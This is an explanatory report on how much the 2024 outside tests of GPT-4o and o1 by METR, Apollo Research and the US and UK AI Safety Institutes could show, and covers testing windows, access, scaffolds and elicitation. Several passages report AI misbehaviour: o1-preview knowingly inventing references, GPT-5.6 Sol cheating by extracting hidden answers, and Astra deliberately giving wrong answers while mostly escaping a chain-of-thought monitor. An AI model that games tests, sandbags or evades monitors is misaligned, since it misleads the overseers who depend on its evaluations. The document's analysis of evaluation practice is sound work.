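# What External Evaluators Said About the Limits of Their 2024 Tests of GPT-4o and o1

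## The tests, the testers and what elicitation means

GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 are large language models that OpenAI released in May, September and December 2024. GPT-4o accepts text, images, audio and video, and can answer in speech. The o1 models, which include the smaller, faster o1-mini, write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

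Four outside organisations tested one or more of these models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping with biological weapons or working for long stretches without supervision. Two were private organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and the others were the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI). OpenAI included summaries of METR's and Apollo's work in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The testers also warned, sometimes mildly and sometimes bluntly, that the models could probably do more than the tests had shown.

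### Elicitation, agents and bounds

Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show the most it can do. Suppose a tester asks a model to find the largest file in a folder and adds that it may run commands. The model writes the right command in the middle of a paragraph, but the software only runs commands placed between two fixed markers, so nothing runs. The model then guesses a file name and gets it wrong. To elicit the ability, the tester adds two lines to the prompt that show the exact format for a command. The model itself is unchanged, but it now issues the command properly, reads the listing and names the right file.

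That example is invented, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports a real case of the same problem. The version of o1 that the two government institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the model recover from errors, and the scores they published were measured with these changes in place.

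Better prompts are the easiest form of elicitation. Testers can also supply more tools, allow more attempts, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company fine-tuned a research-only version of GPT-4o for its biology tests so that it would answer risky questions, since a refusal can hide what a model knows. The number of attempts also affects the score. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o had a pass@10 score of 19% on high-school-level hacking challenges.

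In those hacking tests GPT-4o worked as an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop, issuing commands, seeing the results and continuing. The software that turns a model into an agent is called its scaffold. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and rules for choosing the next step. OpenAI's scaffold allowed up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. Sometimes GPT-4o failed because it missed the insight a challenge required. At other times it printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A scaffold that shortened long output would fix the second problem but not the first. METR uses the term spurious failure for a failed attempt whose cause is probably fixable, such as misuse of a tool. The larger the share of spurious failures, the less a low score can be trusted.

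Luck aside, a model's test score is a lower bound on the highest score that any workable elicitation effort could get from it. The score doesn't show how much higher that maximum might be. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm needs an upper bound, a level that testers can show the model does not exceed. A score alone can't establish one, because the claim also covers elicitation efforts that nobody has made yet. The tester has to argue for it on other grounds. It would help, for instance, if several rounds of work on the scaffold had stopped raising the score, or if the remaining failures plainly came from the model.

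METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had to explain that its agents' failure at a task did not show that GPT-4 could not do it. In the discussion under *ARC Evals new report*, a reader who had never run an agent before described signing up for a publicly available one and reaching one of the goals, counting the dogs in an image, in about 20 minutes. The evaluators replied that they had never claimed GPT-4 could not do this, only that the example agents they used had not done it. METR made the same distinction in September 2024, when it found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

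Even a lower bound needs checking. In OpenAI's own autonomy tests, the automated grader passed a few GPT-4o runs that hadn't done the task. One of them started a web server on the remote machine, as asked, but ignored the requirement that the server get its answers from a language model. OpenAI caught this by reading the runs manually.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training, and it may differ from the version released to the public. OpenAI (2024) notes in its December system card for o1 that METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of that model.

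### The four testers

METR is a research nonprofit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, because a model with that ability might copy itself to other machines or speed up AI research. According to *Evaluation reports*, METR's list of its work, METR evaluated GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 in partnership with OpenAI and took no payment.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. It worked with OpenAI as an independent lab, and OpenAI summarised its findings in the system cards.

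US AISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, tested o1's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Under an August 2024 memorandum with OpenAI, it was to receive access to major new models before and after their release. NIST announced the memorandum in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

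UK AISI has a wider brief, which includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Its access to OpenAI's models dated back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that OpenAI and other leading companies agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations.

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, and the British one became the AI Security Institute. None of the four testers could compel OpenAI to hand over a model. British testing still depends on the companies' goodwill, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* shows.

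### Which models they tested, and when

The published evaluations came in three rounds, one for each release. The September results for o1-preview and o1-mini appeared alongside OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. The December card for the finished o1 has the same title.

| Release | Tester | Version tested | Domain | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | METR | GPT-4o, after its text launch | Autonomous capabilities | METR, 7 August 2024 |
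| GPT-4o | Apollo Research | GPT-4o, after its text launch | Reasoning about itself and about others, as ingredients of scheming | OpenAI, 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | METR | o1-preview and o1-mini | Autonomous capabilities; AI research and development | METR, 12 September 2024 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Apollo Research | o1-preview and o1-mini | Scheming | OpenAI, 12 September 2024 |
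| o1 | METR | An earlier checkpoint of o1 | Autonomous capabilities | Summary: OpenAI, 5 December 2024; report: METR, 31 January 2025 |
| o1 | Apollo Research | A pre-release version of o1 | Scheming | OpenAI, 5 December 2024 |
| o1 | US AISI and UK AISI | A pre-release version with tool-calling faults | Cyber; biology; software and AI development | NIST, 18 December 2024 |

METR tested GPT-4o, running as a simple agent, on a suite of long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use, and compared its scores with those of people working under various time limits. METR reports 77 tasks in 30 families, while OpenAI reports 86 in 31. METR ran the tests, so its figure is safer to use.

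METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI had released it in text, so it is a mistake to describe all of these evaluations as pre-deployment testing, as people commonly do. OpenAI writes in the card that it worked with the two groups "following the text output only deployment" of the model. The public had been using GPT-4o in text since May, and the results appeared in August, too late to affect the decision to launch the text model. OpenAI was still rolling out the voice features at that point, but the two assessments dealt mainly with text and vision.

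Some outsiders did see GPT-4o earlier. OpenAI recruited more than 100 red teamers, people who probe a model for harmful behaviour, to test successive versions from early March to late June 2024. The first ten worked on early checkpoints and could only hold single-turn conversations. The red teaming was open-ended exploration, much of it about voice, and it doesn't replace scored tasks that test for autonomy or scheming.

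US AISI had no agreement that would have given it access to GPT-4o before May. On 1 August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that his team was still working on an agreement with the institute. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduces the post.

It is less clear whether UK AISI tested GPT-4o before its launch. The institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, a week after GPT-4o came out, and identified the models only by colour names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) quoted a BBC editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that GPT-4o was among them. She was almost certainly right, because UK AISI ran those tests in April on publicly available models, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. A private test is still possible, because the institute was also testing some models before release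 by then. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, announced the start of that work in February, and by May the institute had tested at least one unnamed frontier model ahead of deployment. A private test of GPT-4o would have been somewhat exceptional, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, cited Politico's reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give the agreed early access. Neither government institute published any findings on GPT-4o before its launch, and their o1 report of December 2024 includes the model only for comparison.

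The timing was better for o1, because US AISI and UK AISI shared their findings with OpenAI before the release on 5 December. OpenAI left the findings out of that day's system card, however, and they became public 13 days later. METR published its full report eight weeks after the release.

### OpenAI's rules for release in 2024

OpenAI decided which models it could release under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks. The policy covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical, both pre-mitigation (as a research version without the safety training added before release) and with the safeguards in place. The worst category set the overall rating. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated Medium or below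 after mitigation, and could develop it further only if it rated High or below. The steps between levels were large. In autonomy, a model reached Medium if it could reliably chain together varied actions and acquire resources, or use basic scaffolding to complete well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase. High required open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that would bring the model significantly closer to improving itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The policy also required OpenAI to set these ratings with the "best known capability elicitation techniques". This made sense because rating a model Medium puts an upper bound on its capabilities, by claiming that they fall short of High.

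## How many days the testers had

Good elicitation takes time, and METR had at most two weeks with the first o1 models. According to OpenAI's September 2024 system card, METR received o1-preview-early on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. That gave it 14 days with o1-preview-early, 12 with o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September, three days after METR finished.

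METR had o1-preview, the larger of the two models about to be released to the public, for six days, from Tuesday 3 September to the following Monday. That span included five working days, counting both the first and last day. METR had already spent eight days with the early version and could reuse whatever it had learned about how that model handled tools. The time it had to get to know o1-preview was therefore effectively more than six days but less than the combined 14.

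OpenAI writes in its summary that METR could not set an upper bound "during the period they had model access". It attributes this to the model's strong reasoning and planning, a substantial rise in performance after a little work on the scaffold, and a high rate of probably fixable failures that remained after that work. The rising scores and remaining failures are what one would expect if testing ended before the work was finished.

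OpenAI gives no dates for Apollo's tests of the same models. It says only that Apollo used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort", so it's unclear whether Apollo ran out of time or never planned to do more. The red teamers had longer, from early August to mid-September, but their work was open-ended, as it had been with GPT-4o.

### What the days are spent on

It may seem that a tester with a ready-made set of tasks needs only to connect the model, start the tests and read off the score. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a longer job in their joint report on o1:

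1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a set of development tasks and read through the results for anything that might have held the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments to fix what they had found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they went back to the development tasks and worked on making those bugs rarer.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

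US AISI's hacking tests took 400 attempts per model (40 tasks, ten tries each), but testers can shorten the machine time fairly easily by running attempts side by side, as long as the developer's servers keep up. They don't always keep up. OpenAI's September card attributes an imprecise comparison in METR's tests of AI research ability to "API speed issues". The reading and fixing are harder to speed up, because a person has to work out why a run failed, and the second round of fixes can't start until testers have seen what still goes wrong in the first full run.

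A short window therefore cuts off the last steps, 4 and 5. A tester who stops after step 3 still has a normal-looking score for every task, but those scores include more failures that could have been fixed.

The institutes reached the second full run with o1, but they still expected users to find more techniques for improving the model's performance, because users would have more time to learn how to work with it. They wrote that they could draw clearer conclusions with a longer test, more resources, a wider range of agent designs, and monitoring of the released model under realistic conditions.

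In early 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation along with a set of test tasks, and gave a rough estimate of the time needed. It hoped that a small team could carry out the procedure "within a month", once the team was set up and had experience of such evaluations. Six days is about a fifth of a month, and 14 days is a little under half.

The comparison is rough. METR's month was a hopeful guess about what a team could manage, and METR knew the procedure better than anyone. But it made the guess before the o1 models existed, and in September it had to learn how a new kind of model behaved inside an agent. METR also warned that the procedure was labour-intensive and could still underestimate a model, since some easily fixed weaknesses never show up as a specific failure that a tester could spot, so even a full month would not have guaranteed an upper bound.

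### The missing dates for o1, and the releases that followed

Neither OpenAI nor any of the four testers appears to have published the dates of access to the finished o1. The institutes say only that they had a "limited period of access" before the release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the models for which a public source gives some length of access, and o1 isn't among them. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it, so its dates are a little less certain than those in the system cards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institutes finished their second full run after one week or six.

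GPT-4o is a different case. METR and Apollo assessed it after its text launch, so the launch could not cut their work short.

From 2025 on, the record is better, mostly because METR began to state how long it had worked.

| Model and release | Tester | Dates of access or testing | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 26 August to 9 September | 14 days in all, 6 with o1-preview | OpenAI |
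| o1, December 2024 | METR, Apollo, US AISI and UK AISI | Not published | "Limited" (the institutes) | US AISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | From a week before release | 7 days | METR; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not published | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First version on 10 July, preliminary results on 1 August | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | First version on 4 November, preliminary findings on 14 November | 2 weeks | miclchen |
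| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 2 to 9 April | 8 days, counting both ends | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published | Not published | METR (2026) |

METR says it had three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini, which may well be the same period as OpenAI's fifteen working days. METR still considered this too short. TechCrunch, in a report excerpted by Briefly as *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, quoted METR as saying that it had worked "in a relatively short time", had tried only simple scaffolds, and expected that more elicitation would raise the scores.

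Testing windows got somewhat longer during 2025 and then varied, with no steady trend. Anthropic also gave testers little time. According to miclchen's list, UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025 and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Apollo got its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the launch, and declined to give any formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Declining was more informative than reporting a low score with a caveat, because it is harder to mistake for reassurance.

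The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls a testing window of at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had ten business days in total with the o1-preview family, counting the first and last days and excluding the American Labor Day holiday. Of the OpenAI releases in the table whose windows are known, only GPT-5 could have reached the EU's figure, since there were exactly 20 business days from 10 July through 6 August, the day before its release. It is unclear whether METR kept its access that long, and its evaluation took three weeks.

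Still, how much a tester can conclude depends on more than the number of days. METR had about as long with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as with the o1-preview family, and it could not complete an exact comparison between its own scaffold and Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding, which it attributed to infrastructure. Yet this time METR was willing to set a rough upper bound on both the model and what OpenAI might develop over the following six months. It could do so because it had several years of results to extrapolate from, and because it took on trust OpenAI's answers to questions about the model that outside testing could not have resolved.

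METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", for reasons that had little to do with how many days it had. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither number robust. More days might have helped METR rewrite its tasks, but wouldn't have settled how to score the cheating.

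According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released Sol to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks. A staged release gives testers more time before the public gets the model. However, METR published its evaluation on the first day of the preview, so the published results did not benefit from the extra weeks. METR has also begun to work on a longer timescale. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October.

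### The reports of 2025 and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025, days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other outlets repeated the story. The newspaper spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Some testers had less than a week for o3. They had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose headline quotes a current tester's word "reckless".

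TechBriefly reports that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months of work. Every testing period in the table is much shorter than that.

The published dates support the claim that testers had only days, but they place the change before 2025. METR already had only days for testing in September 2024, and the 15 days it had with o3 and o4-mini were double what it had with GPT-4.5. Other testers may still have had less than a week, since OpenAI could give different groups different amounts of time. The six months for GPT-4 are harder to check because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before that model's release, but did not state how long any of them had access.

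Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, defended the company's practice as a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also said automated testing had made the work faster and that the checkpoints testers received were nearly identical to the final models.

The point about automation is fair for the parts of an evaluation that a machine can do. But automation doesn't help much with reading results and repairing agents, as the two institutes did, and those are the steps that a short window restricts. The claim about checkpoints is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures from September 2024. On high-school-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% and the final version solved 43.0%, a difference OpenAI called "nontrivial".

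## Which models, information and tools the testers were given

OpenAI's September figures showed that two versions of one model can score quite differently. This was also a problem for assessing the finished o1, because METR tested an earlier checkpoint and two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, tested the early version whose tool-calling faults they had to work around. The institutes wrote that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of their tests, and they declined to make any claim about other versions.

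Their report is a little unclear about which version of o1 the institutes tested. Its list of models describes "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", while its disclaimer describes a pre-deployment version and warns that an updated one could give different results. The disclaimer is more reliable here because the institutes tested the model before its release.

Testing an older version of a model usually lowers the score, since later training tends to fix faults of this kind, but there are exceptions. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, with 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 13% of the university-level challenges and the older o1-preview solved 25%. o1 was also slightly behind on the high-school and professional sets. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. So adding a few points to METR's o1 result can't correct for the difference in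 versions.

OpenAI didn't test the exact production model either. It describes the o1 in its risk tests as near-final and warns that the released model's scores may vary. But it tested throughout training and again just before launch, so it had a much better chance of noticing a late jump in ability. The outside red teamers also saw several versions of o1 between October and early December 2024.

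### Tool formats and training details

A model learns to call tools in the format its developer used in training. One developer might put each command between a particular pair of markers, and another might use a structured record with named fields. If a tester's agent uses a different format, the model has to rely on written instructions alone, and each formatting mistake wastes a step or makes the model fail the task.

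OpenAI's December card states that METR tested o1 without the tool-use formats from the model's training, or other training details that would have helped it understand the model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI cites this as one reason not to treat METR's result as an upper bound. Even after adapting its agent, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, with misuse of tools among the causes.

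This is odd to find in OpenAI's own document, because OpenAI had the missing information and could have shared it. The card doesn't say why it didn't. OpenAI may have wanted to protect trade secrets, but that need not have prevented sharing, since METR received more sensitive material under a non-disclosure agreement in later years.

It is hard to tell how much the formats would have helped. The institutes used the models' function-calling interfaces, which let a developer specify how a model should format its commands, and still ran into faults with o1. Some of these faults therefore probably came from the early model itself, and documentation would not have fixed them. METR's checkpoint may have had the same weakness. Without the training details, METR had little way to tell whether a failure came from a wrong format or an unfinished model.

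### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

OpenAI let the testers build scaffolds. METR tailored one to o1, and Apollo ran the model as an agent with a command line. US AISI and UK AISI built agents that could run shell commands and Python scripts and edit files. For hacking tasks, they added Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code.

OpenAI did not release o1's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), so outside testers could fine-tune it only if OpenAI offered a way to do it.

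Neither OpenAI's card nor the institutes' account of their general methods mentions any outside tester fine-tuning o1. OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the improvements that might have raised METR's result, which implies that METR did little or none. OpenAI does not state whether it offered METR the option. The institutes describe changes to prompts, tools and error handling, and OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work describes only prompting. This evidence does not show whether OpenAI refused anyone fine-tuning access. It may have, or the testers may not have asked for access or had time to use it.

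Fine-tuning o1 on a modest set of examples might have taught it the format of METR's tools and removed many of the failures that came from misusing them. The lack of fine-tuning matters more for some risks than for others. A score without it is a reasonable guide to what members of the public who can't fine-tune the model could get from it, but a poor guide to what OpenAI could do in-house or what a thief could do with stolen weights. METR's main concerns, self-copying and faster AI research, could arise inside a company before the public has access.

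### The hidden chain of thought

Apollo worked without o1's chain of thought and instead prompted the model for brief summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI does not state in the December system card whether METR could read the full chain of thought or how much reasoning METR's settings allowed.

Models of this type generally score better when they reason for longer. The institutes note that the models had settings for the randomness and length of responses, but in their general methods they specify only the randomness, which they set to the value that had worked best in simple trials.

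Hiding a model's reasoning from testers makes it harder for them to find out why a run failed. An agent that submits a wrong answer may have misread a tool's output, believed it was nearly out of steps, or never had the right idea. The agent's commands alone are often consistent with all three explanations. METR's estimate of spurious failures and any decision about what to fix next both depend on telling them apart. Hiding the reasoning does not by itself lower a score, because the model reasons the same way whether or not anyone can read it.

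OpenAI could read the reasoning, and it used a monitor built on GPT-4o to check 102,443 chains of thought that o1-preview had produced in reply to artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 180 as deceptive. In 43 of those, the model had made something up and its reasoning contained evidence that it knew this, mostly when a user had asked for references that it could not look up. The counts are rough, because the monitor was 92% accurate on a small validation set. An outside tester without the reasoning could not have made even a rough count, because the answer alone would not show whether the model had invented a false reference knowingly or by mistake.

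### Refusals and OpenAI's own versions

OpenAI also had pre-mitigation versions of o1, which lacked the released model's safety training. It tried to test what it called the "worst known case" by combining these versions with custom training, scaffolds and prompts.

Most scoring systems count a refusal as a wrong answer, which can lower a model's score substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question biology test on laboratory know-how that rarely appears in print. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63.33% (38 questions). When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90% (54 questions). That change moved Astra from well below to well above the experts' baseline of 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning level.

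The adjusted figure is deliberately generous, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. On a test of mistakes in published laboratory protocols, the same adjustment raised the score by only four points, from 41.36% to 45.37%. OpenAI avoided the problem in its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities by using a "helpful-only" version of Astra.

The version of o1 that the institutes tested in 2024 lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for release, which probably made it refuse less often. Fewer refusals would tend to raise its scores and the tool-calling faults to lower them, but the institutes did not estimate the size of either effect. OpenAI does not state whether METR's checkpoint had been through safety training. Refusals probably mattered less to METR, because much of its suite was ordinary engineering and research work, and OpenAI does not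 list refusals among the reasons to doubt METR's result.

Even with all this access, OpenAI described its own results as a lower bound, saying that more prompting, further fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside partners had seen. The outside testers had less access, so their results could hardly support a firmer claim.

### What later testers received

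OpenAI gave METR much more access and information for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions: METR could examine the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether it knew of anything that would make METR's measurements misleading. METR had an AI system review the reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

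As conditions of receiving the extra information, METR let OpenAI review its report before publication and left some material out. Lucas Sato of METR told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the omissions were details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

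In November 2025, METR published a summary of the assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had taken on trust from OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared with METR any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. The last assurance addresses a gap in METR's 2024 access, which did not include even the tool formats.

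A developer's own tools don't always raise the score, though. In an inexact comparison, METR found that the model had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex and about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

By June 2026, METR had most of what it had lacked with o1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it was given the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It does not list fine-tuning access.

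| Kind of access | METR, o1 | Apollo Research, o1 | US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | OpenAI, o1 | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Earlier checkpoint | Pre-release version | Early version with tool-calling faults | Versions throughout training, up to a near-final one | Final checkpoint |
| Tool formats and training details | Not given | Not stated | Function-calling interface; training details not stated | Its own records | Codex setup guide; questionnaire answers |
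| Fine-tuning | Apparently not done; not stated whether offered | Not stated | Not stated | Custom training | Not listed |
| Chain of thought | Not stated | Not given | Not stated | Full text | Full text |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Some release safeguards missing | Pre-mitigation versions | "Railfree" version |

The entries for o1 follow OpenAI's December card and the institutes' description of their general methods.

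METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood informally that the reviewers were checking for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as formal oversight. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says that some of its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

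Access to the reasoning may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted. But a clean-looking chain of thought is now weaker evidence of honest effort than it was for earlier models. When UK AISI tested Astra, it did not always receive the summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattack runs.

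Under the newest arrangement, outside testers work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first embedded assessors. Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, from training to internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Both projects concern how models behave and how well OpenAI would detect problems, so they don't replace the 2024 capability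 tests.

The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Altman pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the pilot fell short of the pledge. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

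## How METR adapted its agents and how far the scores rose

METR ran all three models as agents on long computer tasks. For o1-preview and o1, it also built a scaffold that suited the model better, and the scores rose enough to change each model's ranking. Only the scaffold had changed, so METR had good reason to think more work would raise the scores again.

### The tasks and the human comparison

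METR's suite for GPT-4o had 77 tasks in 30 families, or groups of related tasks. An early copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o system card gives the same numbers, so the higher numbers in a later copy probably reflect a change to the card rather than a second test. METR intended the tasks to test abilities an agent would need to copy itself or speed up AI research. An agent that fails most of them because it lacks those abilities is unlikely to manage either, though one that passes might still be unable to do both.

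METR also compared the models with people who attempted the tasks under different time limits. In an invented example, people solve 30% of the tasks with half an hour for each, 45% with an hour and 55% with two hours. An agent that solves 54% is then about level with people who have two hours.

An agent with a two-hour result may have finished in ten minutes. It may also have matched the people by doing very well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so the result doesn't show that it can do most two-hour tasks. METR later adopted a different measure, the time horizon, so a two-hour result from 2024 doesn't belong on the same chart as the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

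The human comparison can also be unfair to the agent. METR (2024) warns in its March elicitation guidelines that a task may be harder for an agent than for the people who set the baseline. For example, a website may block visitors that behave like bots, or the people may have relied on information that the agent could not get. METR treats such cases as bugs in the task and does not count them against the model.

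### GPT-4o in a simple agent

METR ran GPT-4o in a simple agent and made only simple attempts to draw out better performance. GPT-4o performed better than OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. A later copy of OpenAI's card states more flatly that METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

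The two accounts are compatible, because a small lead on a suite of this size could be luck. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each of 77 independent tasks and tried each once, its score would fall between about 39% and 61% in 95% of repeats. Running each task several times narrows that range, but tasks in the same family resemble one another, so the suite provides less independent evidence than 77 unrelated tasks would.

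OpenAI's own autonomy tests give some idea of how GPT-4o failed as an agent. It scored 0% over 100 trials on tasks an AI would need to do to copy itself and acquire resources. It also failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks. It could often do the individual steps, such as logging in to a remote machine, but it spent a lot of time debugging simple mistakes by trial and error, some of them caused by misusing an API, the interface through which one program calls another.

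Under METR's guidelines, some mistakes of this sort would count as fixable and others as real failures, but a raw score of zero includes both. If a model misuses the agent's tools because the prompt never explained them, a paragraph of instructions solves the problem on every task. If the model lacks a fact about one unfamiliar piece of software, a hint helps only on that task, so METR counts the failure as real.

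METR's August ranking therefore describes models in a simple agent. It doesn't show how far a determined user could have pushed GPT-4o.

### o1-preview as an adviser

In METR's basic agent scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. OpenAI reports that o1-preview and o1-mini seemed to struggle to use tools and to respond sensibly to what the tools returned. But METR found them better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans, and giving advice or suggesting corrections.

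That is an odd profile for an agent. It resembles a consultant who can diagnose a fault over the telephone but fumbles with the screwdriver. METR responded by changing the division of labour, so that the o1 models gave advice and other models acted on it. The adapted scaffold had three roles, which it went through for every action:

1. The advisor reads the task and everything that has happened so far, and writes advice on what to do next.
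2. The actor reads the advice and proposes several possible actions, such as different commands to run.
3. The rater compares the proposals and picks one.
4. The scaffold carries out the chosen action and adds the result to the record, and the advisor starts again.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes. The advisor suggests reading the error log before changing the code. The actor proposes six commands. Two contain typos, one opens the wrong file, one would print the whole log and fill the context window, and two would print the last few lines. The rater picks one of the last two. A simple agent would have generated only one command, which could have been any of the six, and run it.

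Selection of this kind can help a lot on long tasks because errors compound. Suppose, in another invented example, that a task has ten steps and all of them have to go right. An agent that chooses well 90% of the time at each step completes the task in about 35% of its runs. If selection raises that rate to 97%, the agent completes the task in about 74% of its runs. Selection helps less when the proposals all share one mistake. A model that has misunderstood the format for calling a tool will probably get it wrong in all six proposals, which leaves the rater no correct one to choose.

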